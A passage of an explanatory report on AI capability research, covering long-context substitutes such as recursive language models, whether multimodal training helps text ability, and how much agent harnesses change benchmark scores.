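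Whole codebases are a harder case. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about codebases of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens. When it read the code directly, it answered 24% correctly, about what guessing among four options would give. Some of the codebases exceeded its context window, so the score doesn't show how well it would have used a longer one.

Agents also fill the context window as they work, because each command and its output adds to the context. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens on long tasks, which is more than its window can hold. This is partly because it can keep notes. When Anthropic let its models keep files while playing the card game *Slay the Spire*, the performance of Fable 5, the stronger model, improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's, though the notes didn't lengthen either model's window.

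OpenAI has also moved away from relying on the context window alone. Its agent software, Codex, used to summarise earlier work whenever the window filled up, and each summary could drop details such as why a fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced notes that carry over from one window to the next and made earlier windows searchable.

### Substitutes at similar cost

Retrieval, summaries and notes all let a system handle more text than its model can take in. Zhang and colleagues propose another method, the recursive language model (RLM). The harness stores the input as a variable in a Python program and gives the model little more than the input's length and opening. The model then writes code that searches the text, splits it up and calls a model on the pieces. For the 200-page contract, the main model would never have to take in the whole text. Its program might go through the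 clauses one by one, use a smaller model to check whether each one limits liability, and collect the answers in a list.

They compared this with the alternatives, using GPT-5 throughout as the main model. Each cell gives the score and the average cost per question.

| Method | Questions about code (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | Research questions (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
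|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0, input too long | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent with keyword search | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Agent that summarises as it reads | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| RLM that can call GPT-5-mini | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The system answered 91% of the research questions correctly, using inputs at least 20 times as long as GPT-5's window. Using a longer window instead would not have been cheaper. Zhang and colleagues estimate that even GPT-5-mini, if its window could hold all the documents, would cost $1.50 to $2.75 per question to read them.

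On OOLONG, where the whole input fits, the RLM cost three times as much as direct reading and scored 12 points higher, which is about six questions out of 50. GPT-5 had no run with a tripled budget, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. The RLM also cost more on OOLONG-Pairs, but the rise from 0.1 to 58.0 is too large to explain that way, even with only 20 questions.

The RLM's two main competitors had handicaps. The agent with keyword search received the whole prompt at the start, so it ran into the same limit as GPT-5 on the code questions, and its score of 22.0 is weak evidence about retrieval. The summarising agent used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write its summaries. In a second set of runs with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, where this handicap did not apply, the RLM's lead over the summarising agent shrank from 21 points to 7 on the research questions and from 10 to 4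 on OOLONG, but grew from 4 to 6 on code. The RLM was also far cheaper on the research questions ($0.84 against $8.98) and scored far higher on OOLONG-Pairs (23.1 against 0.3).

How much the method helps also depends on the model. Letting the called models make further calls raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58 to 76. The same change lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on code from 56 to 44, because its programs often contained errors that carried over into the further calls. Qwen3-8B, a small model, used the method poorly until the researchers trained it on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks, which improved its results by a median of 28%.

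### Added ability or added room

Whether a longer window adds ability depends on what the task requires from the text. If the answer lies in a few passages, a longer window mainly lets the model read more material, and retrieval or a search program can do the same job at lower cost. Du, Tian and colleagues found that a long prompt may even hurt performance. Someone asking about one clause of a contract may get a better answer by pasting in that clause and the definitions it relies on than all 130,000 tokens.

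The length of the context window matters more when nobody can tell in advance which parts of a text are related. In the contract example, the definition on page 4 may share no words with the clause it changes, so a keyword search or a clause-by-clause program may miss the connection. A model learning a task from a thousand examples also needs most of them in its window at once. In these cases, a long window lets a model do something it couldn't do with a short one, provided its training enables it to use the extra length.

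To measure the effect of context length directly, researchers could run one model on the same long tasks with its full window and with a cap of, say, 100,000 tokens, each time with and without notes and search. The comparisons above change the software or the model instead. They suggest that a cap would reduce a leading agent's performance less than the tenfold cut in window size implies, because its harness already saves and retrieves most of what no longer fits. Scores on tests such as GraphWalks and OOLONG at a fixed length are therefore more useful to a forecaster than the next increase in the advertised window.

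## Tests of added modalities

A text-only model can't read the scanned annex in the contract example, however long its context window is. Developers add images or sound to a language model in two main ways.

The usual way to add images to an existing language model is to attach a trained *encoder*, a network that turns pictures into vectors (lists of numbers). Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, used an encoder with 400 million parameters that turns each picture into 729 vectors. A small second network, the projector, converts these vectors into the form in which the model receives words, and they go into the context alongside the text. The model then trains on captioned pictures and questions about pictures.

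The alternative is *native* training, in which one network learns from text and images from the start. In the simplest version, software cuts a picture into small squares, one layer turns each square into a vector, and the transformer processes the squares and words in the same way. Sound is handled similarly, and Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) turned it into 40 tokens per second in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*. At that rate, an hour of speech takes 144,000 tokens, slightly more than the 200-page contract.

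*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares designs across 457 trained models. When everything was trained from scratch, models with and without a separate encoder reached about the same loss for the same compute. Models built on an existing language model, which had already trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, had an initial advantage. Models trained from scratch caught up on image captions within 100 billion tokens, but could need up to 1 trillion to do so on ordinary text and illustrated documents.

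A new modality lets a model attempt tasks that a text-only model can't, such as reading a chart from its image or responding to speech. It might also improve the model's performance on text tasks, for example in mathematics or law. Most of the dispute is about this possible improvement.

### GPT-4's exams

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares exam results for GPT-4 with vision, GPT-4 without vision, and its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

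| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without vision | GPT-4 with vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bar exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 | 298 |
| SAT Math (out of 800) | 590 | 690 | 700 |
| GRE Quantitative (out of 170) | 147 | 157 | 163 |
| AMC 12, a mathematics competition (out of 150) | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| AMC 10, an easier version (out of 150) | 36 | 36 | 30 |

Vision made no difference to GPT-4's score on 25 of the 34 exams in OpenAI's table, raised it on seven and lowered it on two. On most exams, the score changed far more between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without vision. OpenAI gave only a brief outline of GPT-4's training data and method, so outsiders can't tell whether the versions with and without vision were trained differently or differed only in whether they received the pictures. If only the pictures differed, the table doesn't show whether learning from images improved GPT-4's work in text.

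Exams also understate the value of image input, because the text of a question often reveals much of what its picture shows. According to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), a text-only GPT-4 that didn't receive the images correctly answered 80% of the questions with pictures or graphs in a sample US medical licensing exam, compared with 88% of the questions that had only text.

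A model can sometimes score higher with a written description of a picture than with the picture itself. In *Evaluating GPT-4's Vision Capabilities on Brazilian University Admission Exams* (2023), GPT-4 scored 54.5% on the 2023 mathematics questions without pictures, 65.9% with pictures and 75.0% with captions instead of pictures. The percentages are consistent with a set of 44 questions, so the gap between captions and pictures would be only four answers. Still, having the information apparently mattered more than receiving it as an image.

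### What mixed training does to text ability

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, extended the scaling law for text to pairs of modalities. They ran over 250 experiments on text, speech, images, code and other data, and fitted

loss on both = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − S + A/N^a + B/D^b

L₁ and L₂ are the losses that separate models of the same size would reach on each kind of data. S is the most that training on both kinds together can lower the loss. The last two terms are the loss added by sharing one network with N parameters and one training run of D tokens. They shrink with scale while S stays the same, so in a large enough model the two kinds of data should help each other more than they compete.

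The formula predicted that reaching the crossover for speech and text would take the least compute with about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The researchers then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did better on average than separate speech and text models. However, an average over both modalities can improve even if only speech benefits.

Shukor and colleagues found that the loss of native multimodal models falls with compute at almost the same rate as that of text-only models (exponents of 0.049 and 0.048). Scaling therefore still works when images are added, but this result doesn't show whether adding images improves performance on text.

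Measuring the effect of an added modality requires a matched text-only model, and the result depends on what the researchers match. If both models see the same text and one also gets images, text ability barely changes. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes such a test with models of equal size and reports no loss in language ability. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion text tokens and found about the same average score on 16 text benchmarks with or without as many as 75 billion additional multimodal tokens.

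But the multimodal models in these tests also used more compute. Wu and colleagues therefore estimated how much compute a mixed training run would need to reach the same text loss as a text-only run. The table sets the text-only run at 100 units of compute and splits their estimated totals between text and multimodal data.

| Multimodal tokens per text token | Compute on text | Compute on multimodal data | Total | Text compute saved per unit of multimodal compute |
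|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 0.1 | 95.2 | 9.5 | 104.7 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 91.5 | 18.3 | 109.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 89.9 | 27.0 | 116.9 | 0.37 |

By this estimate, a model learns something about text from multimodal data, but at most half as efficiently as from text itself, and the benefit shrinks as the multimodal share grows. For a developer with plenty of text, adding images carries a penalty of 5% to 17% rather than improving text ability. The multimodal data consisted of captioned pictures and illustrated web documents, so some of the benefit may have come from the words in them.

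Khandelwal and colleagues found a negative effect instead. They calculate from 268 training runs of models with up to 8.3 billion parameters that adding 100 billion image tokens to 1 trillion text tokens cancels the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens. Each image token would therefore cancel the benefit of about half a text token. Audio had almost no effect on text.

One difference is that their models learned to generate pictures as well as interpret them. When the researchers fitted the two tasks separately, text data helped the models interpret pictures but interfered with generating them. Image generation is therefore a plausible source of the conflict, although this result shows how text affects images, not how images affect text.

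Good design can remove most of this conflict. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) also trained models to generate images. Giving text and images separate parameters in part of each layer cut the perplexity on text from 15.93 to 15.13. At 10^21 operations, their multimodal model had a perplexity of 13.3, against 13.6 for a text-only one. With mixture-of-experts models, the multimodal one was slightly worse, at 12.3 against 12.0. Both gaps are about 0.02 in loss, so multimodal training had little effect on text performance.

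The text that accompanies visual data also affects language performance. Tong and colleagues found that adding raw video barely changed perplexity on ordinary web text, while adding captioned pictures made it worse, probably because captions differ from normal prose. On a second, less familiar set of texts, every multimodal mix did slightly worse than text alone. Keh and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed and found that replacing text with captioned images lowered text scores when training began from scratch. When they introduced the images after 80% of the text pretraining, a small share of images did not lower them.

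Later training can do more damage than the pretraining mix. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small text model, on questions about images with no text-only examples. Its score on GSM8K, a school maths test, fell by 23.5 points. Earlier developers had reduced such losses by mixing ordinary text into the training data.

In commercial models, developers now seem to avoid most of the harm that added modalities can do to text performance. In the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which also handles sound and video, scored lower than its text-only counterpart on 10 of 12 text tests, but its average over all 12 was only 1.2 points lower. A later model, described in *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), scored 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than its sibling Qwen3.8-Flash on three coding and office-work tests. The models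 in each pair may also differ in post-training, which could account for gaps this small.

Spatial reasoning is the main exception to the pattern of no gain. Wu and colleagues found that native multimodal models did better on spatial puzzles written entirely in text. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that removing a vision-related pattern from the models' internal activity lowered performance on spatial text tasks but left logic tasks largely unaffected, which suggests that the pattern contributes to the gain. A model trained on pictures may therefore give a better answer about a floor plan described in words, but there is little sign of a similar benefit for contract law.

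### Sight and computer use

Operating a computer is a good test of what sight adds, because software can also describe the screen in words. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks, gives an agent an instruction and a virtual computer in a fixed starting state. The agent clicks, scrolls and types until it finishes or runs out of steps, and a script then checks the computer to see whether the task is done (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). The agent may get a screenshot, an *accessibility tree* (a text list of the buttons and other items on the screen, with their coordinates), or both.

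*OSWorld-Human* (2025) lists results up to mid-2025:

| Agent | What it received | Most steps allowed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text description | 15 | 11.7% |
| GPT-4V (GPT-4 with vision) | Text description and screenshot | 15 | 11.4% |
| GPT-4o | Text description | 15 | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | Text description and screenshot | 15 | 10.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B, a small model trained to operate screens | Screenshot | 100 | 26.5% |
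| Agent S2 harness with Claude 3.7 | Screenshot | 50 | 34.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, full version | Screenshot | 100 | 40.3% |
| Agent S2 harness with Gemini 2.5 | Screenshot | 50 | 41.4% |

Adding the screenshot to the text description raised GPT-4o's score by 0.3 points, or one task. Screenshots alone initially gave worse results, with one early set-up completing only 2.79% of tasks. A year later, the best agents completed about 40% from screenshots alone. The input was no richer, so the rise must have come from better models, training for screen work, better harnesses and more steps.

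Model quality clearly contributed. Replacing Claude 3.7 with Gemini 2.5 in the same harness, with the same step limit, added 7 points. The full version of UI-TARS-1.5 scored 14 points higher than its 7-billion-parameter version. The larger step limits probably helped too, but no pair of results in the table isolates their effect.

Sight can still be useful to the newer agents. OSWorld includes tasks in GIMP, an image editor, and a list of buttons doesn't describe the photograph the user wants to change. Measuring how much the newer agents depend on sight would require running Gemini 2.5 with only the text description, the one run missing from the four-run design. GPT-4o gained only a little from the screenshot, just as it gained only a little from a browser on BrowseComp, where the tool became valuable only after training had taught models to use it.

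Training on text alone can improve a model's reasoning, but apparently not its ability to see. In *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026), training a 7-billion-parameter model on text-only reasoning problems raised all nine of its scores for reasoning about sound and video but worsened its perception. *Lost in the Grid* (2026) describes a model that learned to read game boards from 20,000 questions with every board written out as text. It then located pieces with 100% accuracy on written boards and 20.8% on pictures of boards. Better reasoning in text may therefore explain part of the progress on visual tasks, but only where the model reads the image correctly.

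More recent designs make the choice of input less important. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) combines code, text descriptions and images in one interface, so an agent can use images only where code and text fail. The OSWorld team has also released OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks.

### Could video relieve a shortage of text?

Pretraining uses text faster than people write it. Hwang and colleagues cite a projection that developers will have used all public human text within a decade. They also cite an estimate that the world's video is equivalent to about 1,350 trillion tokens of text, 2.6 times the indexed web. If models could learn from video as they do from text, pretraining could continue to scale. Tong and colleagues make the same case for video, and add that text leaves out information about the physical world.

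Video can replace text as training data only if it does not harm text ability. The experiments show that it is mostly harmless, but they offer much less evidence that it can be a substitute. Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 64 billion tokens of raw video, then gave it and an unmodified copy the same training on image questions. The video-trained model scored 5.1 points higher on image tests and 2.9 higher on video tests, but only 0.9 higher on text tests (48.9 against 48.0). Even that difference may only mean that the later image training did less damage, since the video-trained model's GSM8K score fell by 18.6 points and the copy's by 23.5. The gains on images and video also appeared within the first 30% of the video training and then levelled off. A larger model might keep learning for longer, but a substitute for text would have to keep improving the model over trillions of tokens.

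Wu and colleagues' estimate is more favourable, since it gives multimodal data a positive value for text. A developer that has run out of text might accept using two or three units of compute to save one unit of text training. But their estimate covers at most 0.3 multimodal tokens per text token, and the return was already falling within that range. Multiplying the world's stock of video by a fixed exchange rate would therefore overstate how much video can add.

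Vision also needs a great deal of its own data. Tong and colleagues calculate that, in models that use all their parameters for every token, the best ratio of visual to text data grows with model size as N^0.57. A model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 51 times as much visual data per token of text as one with 1 billion. Mixture-of-experts models narrow this gap. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that repeating the same images quickly loses value, with a second pass worth 63% as much as fresh data, a third 23% and a fifth 3%.

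Unlabelled video also cannot teach a model everything about how sights and words relate. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained small networks on pictures and recordings of digits. To get one digit of the answer, the network had to add the digit in the picture to the one in the recording, so neither input was useful alone. It learned to do this only after about 2,900 examples containing both. Unpaired pictures and recordings made no difference, however many were used. Large models may behave differently, but Tong and colleagues also found that image-text pairs were essential for interpreting and generating pictures.

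A developer short of training text could also repeat the text it has or generate more. The experiments above mostly compare training with added images or video to training without them, so they don't show whether adding video helps more than repeating or generating text.

Video may be more valuable for abilities that text teaches poorly. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict what a robot would see after a given movement. When they started with 50 billion tokens of navigation data, adding 50 billion tokens of ordinary video improved route planning more than adding another 50 billion tokens of navigation data. In a separate test with 200 billion tokens in total, performance was still competitive when navigation data made up as little as 1% of the mix. If text runs short, video is therefore more likely to extend scaling to robotics and other physical tasks than to sustain the past rate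 of progress in mathematics or law.

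## Tests of one model in different agent software

The best OSWorld agents of 2025 had new harnesses as well as new models, so their scores don't show how much either contributed. A direct test keeps the model and the tasks the same and changes only the harness. Researchers published at least a dozen such tests in 2026, many of them on coding. In some, a new harness moved a model's score by more than 20 points, while in others the score changed hardly more than it did when the old harness was run again.

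### One cycle of a coding task

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that prints the wrong date. The harness repeats the same cycle until the work ends:

1. It assembles the context from its own instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model writes a tool request, such as a search for the function that formats dates, and the harness runs it if the agent has permission.
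3. The harness adds the result to the record, shortening it if necessary.
4. It calls the model again, unless the model has declared the bug fixed or the run has reached a limit on time, steps or tokens.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Code with two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while the other two add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each harness sends the model instructions and tool descriptions at every step, which take up 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. When the record of an attempt outgrows the context window, Claude Code and OpenCode summarise it, but mini-SWE-agent does not, so the attempt ends.

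Some harnesses also use helper agents. Triframe, one of the harnesses METR uses, runs helpers before every action. One suggests a strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a plain loop, and Claude Code is a loop whose main agent can start helpers to plan or search the code.

Even a small setting, such as a time limit on commands, can decide whether a model passes a task. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an image-editing task on which the model Kimi K3 started the editor GIMP with a script that had no command to quit. In the harness openJiuwen, the command line stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned an error. The model then found the mistake, checked the image and passed. In the harness Pi, which sets no time limit by default, the same mistake left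 the model waiting until the whole task timed out.

### Studies that found large differences

A 2026 analysis by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that adding the harness to a prediction of benchmark scores improved it more than adding the model did. The analysis used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the scores and costs of 18 models on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work, typically in both a general harness and one built for the test. The initial prediction used only the benchmark and the price of the run, which together explained about 52% of the variation in the log-odds of the scores.

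In the most extreme cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so they equate this saving with roughly two years of progress. But most of their comparisons use one general-purpose harness as the baseline, and if that baseline is weak, every alternative will look good. They also warn that a harness built for one benchmark may not work as well elsewhere.

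*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks that mix several languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code, 80.5% in Hermes, 77.8% in OpenClaw and 69.8% in Codex. GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four. The tasks give partial credit and each score comes from the best of three runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a gap is due to chance.

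The gap is similar on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6, with scores from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. Nine organisations built these harnesses, and some may have worked harder than others to score well on this public test.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a simple loop, a harness that plans before it acts, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. GAIA's questions require an agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace published the predictions and method before collecting any data. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with its best harness than with its worst when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, and 14 points higher when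 those attempts counted as failures. The simple loop also had different web tools, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, which might have done some of the same planning.

### Studies that found small differences

In February 2026, METR checked whether its simple harnesses were making its time horizon estimates too short. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, a loop that takes one action at a time, using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

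METR's tasks run without human help, whereas most people use Claude Code and Codex interactively, so the test doesn't contradict users who say Claude Code changed the way they work. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering more help when there was no user to reply. METR also used the ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which it thought might be much better at using Codex.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models with public parameters in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. GLM-5.3 scored between 95.6% and 96.6%, and Kimi K3 between 96.0% and 97.7%. A third model, Inkling, varied more, from 84.1% to 91.6%. The researchers then divided the variance in whether an attempt succeeded:

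| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Which task it was | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Harness | 0.29% |
| Particular pairings of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Everything else, including chance | 65.0% |

A factor that explains little of this variance can still matter to a user. If a model solved 90% of tasks in one harness and 95% in another, the second would halve the failures, yet the choice of harness would explain less than 1% of the variance in single attempts. Comparing the rows is more useful, and it shows that the model explains about nine times as much of the variance as the harness does.

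In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which reports results for 160 professional tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 24.0% in the Codex harness and 19.1% in the Droid harness, a difference of about eight tasks. Liu and Han compare this 4.9-point spread across harnesses with a 16.8-point spread across twelve models in a single harness. They add that most of these figures come from single runs, so some of the 4.9 points may be due to chance.

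### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on an identical second run, because a model's output is partly random. Liu and Han therefore reran their tests to measure how much scores change by chance. They ran seven models in three agent programs (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. Among the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% switched between success and failure when rerun. The figure was also 13% when the agent software was changed, and 26% when the model was changed.

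However, this measure can miss a useful improvement. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p in one harness and q in another. Two runs in the first harness give different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs in the second with probability 2q(1 − q). One run in each gives different outcomes with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average for the reruns leaves

extra changes from a new harness = (p − q)²

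If a new harness raised the chance of success on every task from 50% to 60%, it would change the outcome on only 1% more of the tasks than a rerun would. The equal figures of 13% therefore don't rule out a 10-point gain.

Pass rates on the other 445 tasks are stronger evidence. Averaged over four models, the pass rates for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on a single model also ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. The reruns showed that a single run can be misleading. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a gap that would have counted as statistically significant on its own.

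Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of these tasks in OpenCode, against 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. A likely cause is that OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't ask the model to continue when its response reached the maximum length. This ended 34 of the OpenCode attempts, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased the successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, although that rise could be due to chance.

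### Why the results differ

Among the strongest models, the choice of harness can affect scores as much as the choice of model. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in the same five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. For a typical model, the best and worst harnesses were 8.3 points apart. Within a typical harness, the best and worst models were 47.9 points apart. Among the five highest-scoring models, the gap between harnesses was 9.6 points and the gap between models was 7.9 points.

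In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models with similar coding scores in three harnesses of their own. The simplest harness had no retries or memory management, while the fullest checked each step and could return to an earlier state. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. The researchers limit their general claim to long tasks and models of similar ability, and don't expect the same ratio everywhere.

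The table below compares typical differences, with medians calculated from the published scores where the studies don't give them.

| Study | Gap between best and worst harness | Gap between best and worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues, 18 models | 8.3 points | 47.9 points |
| The same study, top five models | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Li and colleagues, PolyWorkBench | 7.7 | 15.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues, three similar models | 8.5 | 3.0 |
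| Dan and colleagues | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 4.9 | 16.8 |

The 22-point range for Claude Opus 4.8 on PolyWorkBench is an extreme case, since the typical gap between harnesses in that study is about 8 points. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, found a median gap of 8.6 points across five harnesses. The gap between models varies far more, from 3 to 48 points, depending on which models a study includes. It also tends to grow with the number of models, so a comparison of 18 models and five harnesses makes the choice of model look more important. *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores about as much as choosing the best model, but a different selection of models could change that result.

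#### Connection faults

Some apparent harness effects come from the software that connects a harness to the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) uses a shared adapter, a program that gives each task to the harness and collects its changes to the code. Liu and Han report that one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. The adapter caused this 54-point difference, but a reader who saw only the lower score could attribute it to a weak harness or model.

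Smaller faults are common. Dan and colleagues had to repair some test machines before they could install two of the harnesses. Another 13 attempts failed because the harness and the grading program used different copies of Node, a program for running JavaScript. METR found that its scoring program had rejected correct answers containing extra spaces or line breaks, so it rescored them.

#### Price and token use

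Cost may help explain why Gundlach and colleagues found a large effect when other tests found small ones. Suppose two harnesses both solve 60% of the tasks, but one costs $0.10 per task and the other $10. A comparison of pass rates would show no difference between them, but an analysis that holds price fixed would show a large one, because a $10 run should have solved more tasks.

Other studies also found larger differences in cost or token use than in success. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In Liu and Han's test, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the shortest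 instructions of the three harnesses but used the most tokens, taking 141 steps compared with Claude Code's 104.

Holding price fixed also makes the choice of model appear to matter less, because better models often cost more and the formula's price term captures part of their advantage. Gundlach and colleagues' result is therefore about performance at a given price. It doesn't show that a better harness would raise the best achievable score by more than a better model would.

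#### The choice of benchmark

A harness that does well on one test can do badly on another. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated every task four times in four harnesses. On LOCA-Bench, which requires long plans and a lot of context, MiniMax M3 scored 12.7% in Pi and 87.0% in Codex. On AgentSkillOS, where the agent must choose suitable instructions and deliver finished files, the same model scored 36.4 in Codex and 93.5 in OpenCode. On VitaBench, a test of customer services, all four harnesses scored within 6 points of each other.

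A test can also be too easy to show a difference between harnesses. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks, so a better harness could add only about 4 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. This 22-point gap is three times the gap between the two harnesses on the full set.

### Have newer harnesses raised scores?

To measure how much harnesses have contributed to progress between model generations, researchers need to run one model in old and new versions of a harness, rather than compare harnesses that exist at the same time. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and its result on the 45 hardest tasks was within one task of its result in the current version. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line changed the result by at most one task. They also cite a study of 35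 consecutive releases of another harness, which found no significant gain with the model fixed, although token use nearly doubled.

At least for strong models on bug-fixing tasks, this supports Ryan Greenblatt's earlier judgement that harnesses had added little to general autonomous software engineering. But it doesn't show that harnesses in general have stopped improving. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite an automated search for a better harness, which raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

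### When a harness suits one model and not another

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested five models in four general harnesses, plus Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. Four of their results on 63 Terminal-Bench tasks form the four-run design:

| | OpenHands | Pi |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% |

Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in Pi, a swing of 38 points. Each pairing of model and software had one run of 63 tasks. If the four runs count as separate samples, the margin of error on the swing is about 24 points, so its size is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

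The records of individual attempts suggest why. In Pi, which leaves much of the work to the model, GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its command-line calls. Kimi K3 often left out a required part of its editing requests. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and it ended 48 Kimi runs for this reason. Kimi avoided the problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files, and got its best score there on each of the three benchmarks.

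Models often do well in their own company's harness, but they sometimes do better in another. Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra did not do best in Codex on any of them. On ShellBench, all five OpenAI models had their lowest scores in Claude Code, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had its highest score in Hermes, which neither company makes.

Stronger models don't clearly depend less on their harness. Starace had predicted that they would, but among Anthropic's models, Opus gained the most from harnesses with a planning step on GAIA's harder questions. The 9.6-point gap among ShellBench's top five models also gives little support to predictions that harnesses will soon stop mattering.

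### Training a model inside its harness

Training a model with RL inside one harness can make it fit that harness more closely, because RL reinforces whatever works with the harness's instructions, error messages and request format. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code while adapting Claude Code to Claude, which would give it an advantage that outside companies would find hard to copy. They describe this as speculation, because their data can't show whether it has happened.

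The choice of harness can greatly change how much a model gains from RL. A system called Polar trains a model in any harness by intercepting the harness's calls to the model and reconstructing what the model read and wrote. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues, one model's gain from this training ranged from 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the harness made by the model's own developer, to 22.6 in Codex. The gain in Qwen Code may have been small because the model's earlier training had already prepared it for that harness.

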